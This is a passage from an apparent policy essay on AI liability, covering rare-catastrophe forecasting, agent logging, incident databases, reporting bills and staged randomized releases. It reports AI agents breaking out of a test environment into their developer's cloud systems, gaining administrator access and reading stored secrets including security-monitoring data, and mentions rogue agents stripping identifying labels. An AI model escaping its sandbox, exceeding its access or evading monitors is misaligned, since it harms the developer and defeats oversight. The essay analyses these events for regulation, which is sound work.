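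### A catastrophe that earlier counts would not predict

US road deaths usually change by only a few per cent from year to year, so last year's count is a good forecast of this year's. Past counts are much less useful for forecasting rare disasters. If AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be a 90% chance that its record after ten years showed none.

No AI catastrophe has happened, so the nearest documented example from 2026 is only a warning sign. On July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed its breach, OpenAI's agents used a flaw in a machine beneath their test environment to break into OpenAI's own systems. Axios reports that they gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, some from its security monitoring tool. As far as anyone knows, the agents were only trying to do well in a test.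 A count of earlier injuries from AI agents would have given almost no warning of this, and it gives little idea of what agents with a more harmful goal could do.

A catastrophe might be easy to trace afterwards, perhaps to one model on one day. But tracing it would be of little use to a legal system that deters companies by making them pay for harm, for the reasons that led Weil to propose charging them in advance.

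### Logs, databases and comparison groups

Logging is the most obvious remedy for agent intrusions. Developers could record everything their agents do outside the company and search those records promptly, rather than months later. OpenAI now monitors all traffic from evaluations and from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success, according to its disclosure page, which Forlini quotes. Agents could also carry an identifying label, like a licence plate, when they contact other computers. A rogue agent might remove its label, so the developer would still need to record its traffic from outside the agent.

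Keeping logs of ordinary conversations raises a privacy problem, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor. If a developer kept every conversation in case someone later needed to prove harm, thieves could steal that private information. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted, and the company objected that this broke its promises to them.

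AI incident databases collect cases from many companies, but they mostly list what journalists notice, whereas NHTSA tries to count every fatal crash that meets a fixed definition.

The OECD's *ChatGPT Health Delivers Inaccurate and Alarmist Health Assessments from Apple Health Data* (2026), an entry in a similar collection, is an AI-generated summary of tests by The Washington Post. It warns of confusion and anxiety among users but gives no count of people harmed. Entries like this can alert regulators to a problem, but regulators can't use them to calculate a rate of harm because nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed.

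Mandatory reporting would fill some of the gaps, but legislators tend to require reports only of dramatic events. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require reports of events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, or a model hiding its actions from monitors. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill exempts events during structured testing, which would probably have excused OpenAI from reporting the breach. Developers also can't report harms they haven't connected to their models, just as doctors couldn't report heart attacks they didn't connect to Vioxx.

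The most promising way to trace diffuse harm is a staged release in which a company gives a new model to a random half of its users, leaves the rest with the old one, and compares what happens to the two groups. Suppose the harm is suicide, which kills about 14 in 100,000 Americans a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase, the company would need about 37 million people in each group for a month, or 3 million for a year. No drug trial comes close to that size, but the largest chatbots have enough users.

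The company would not see the deaths in its own data, so someone would have to link accounts to official records without exposing the users. The comparison also works only if the model doesn't affect the second group, but a model that changes the news or the job market affects people who have never used it. Randomly assigning users to one of two models can't show whether both are harmful.

A company may also drop a study if it dislikes the results. Court filings that became public in November 2025 allege that Meta dropped one in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Meta said the study's method was flawed. Unless the law requires companies to register such studies in advance and publish the results, outsiders will mostly hear about reassuring results.

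Insurance helps little with diffuse harm, because insurers charge for the claims they expect to pay, and harm that nobody can trace to a product produces no claims. A compulsory fee based on measured harm across all users could work better, but comparison studies would have to measure that harm first.

### What untraceable harm does to the release date

In the earlier weekly model, a maker whose product will be useful for 26 weeks earns most by releasing it at once if it expects to pay for less than about 35% of the harm. So if two-thirds of an AI system's harm is too diffuse to trace, its maker has no financial reason to test it for even a week, although it will pay in full for the other third. Society would still do best if the maker waited about eight weeks.

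Liability can do more to prevent agent intrusions, because the maker can expect to pay for them. But it needs to affect decisions made well before release. OpenAI says that one of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype it never intended to release, so delaying its release would not have helped. The company needed to delay the test until its test environment was secure.

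When to check for misuse depends on whether the developer will be able to trace it later. A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse during a staged release. For an open-weight model, the developer has to do nearly all its misuse testing before publishing the weights. Decisions about possible catastrophes also have to come before release, and the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to leave them to the developer alone.

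Longer testing before release would do much less to catch slow effects on users' mental health. The extra risk from Vioxx took 18 months to appear in a trial, and few AI companies could hold a model back for that long. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for about 21 months, so a harm that took 18 months to appear would have become visible about three months before OpenAI removed the model. A regulator would therefore have to follow users from one model to the next, and be able to order changes to the current model based on harm that earlier models caused.
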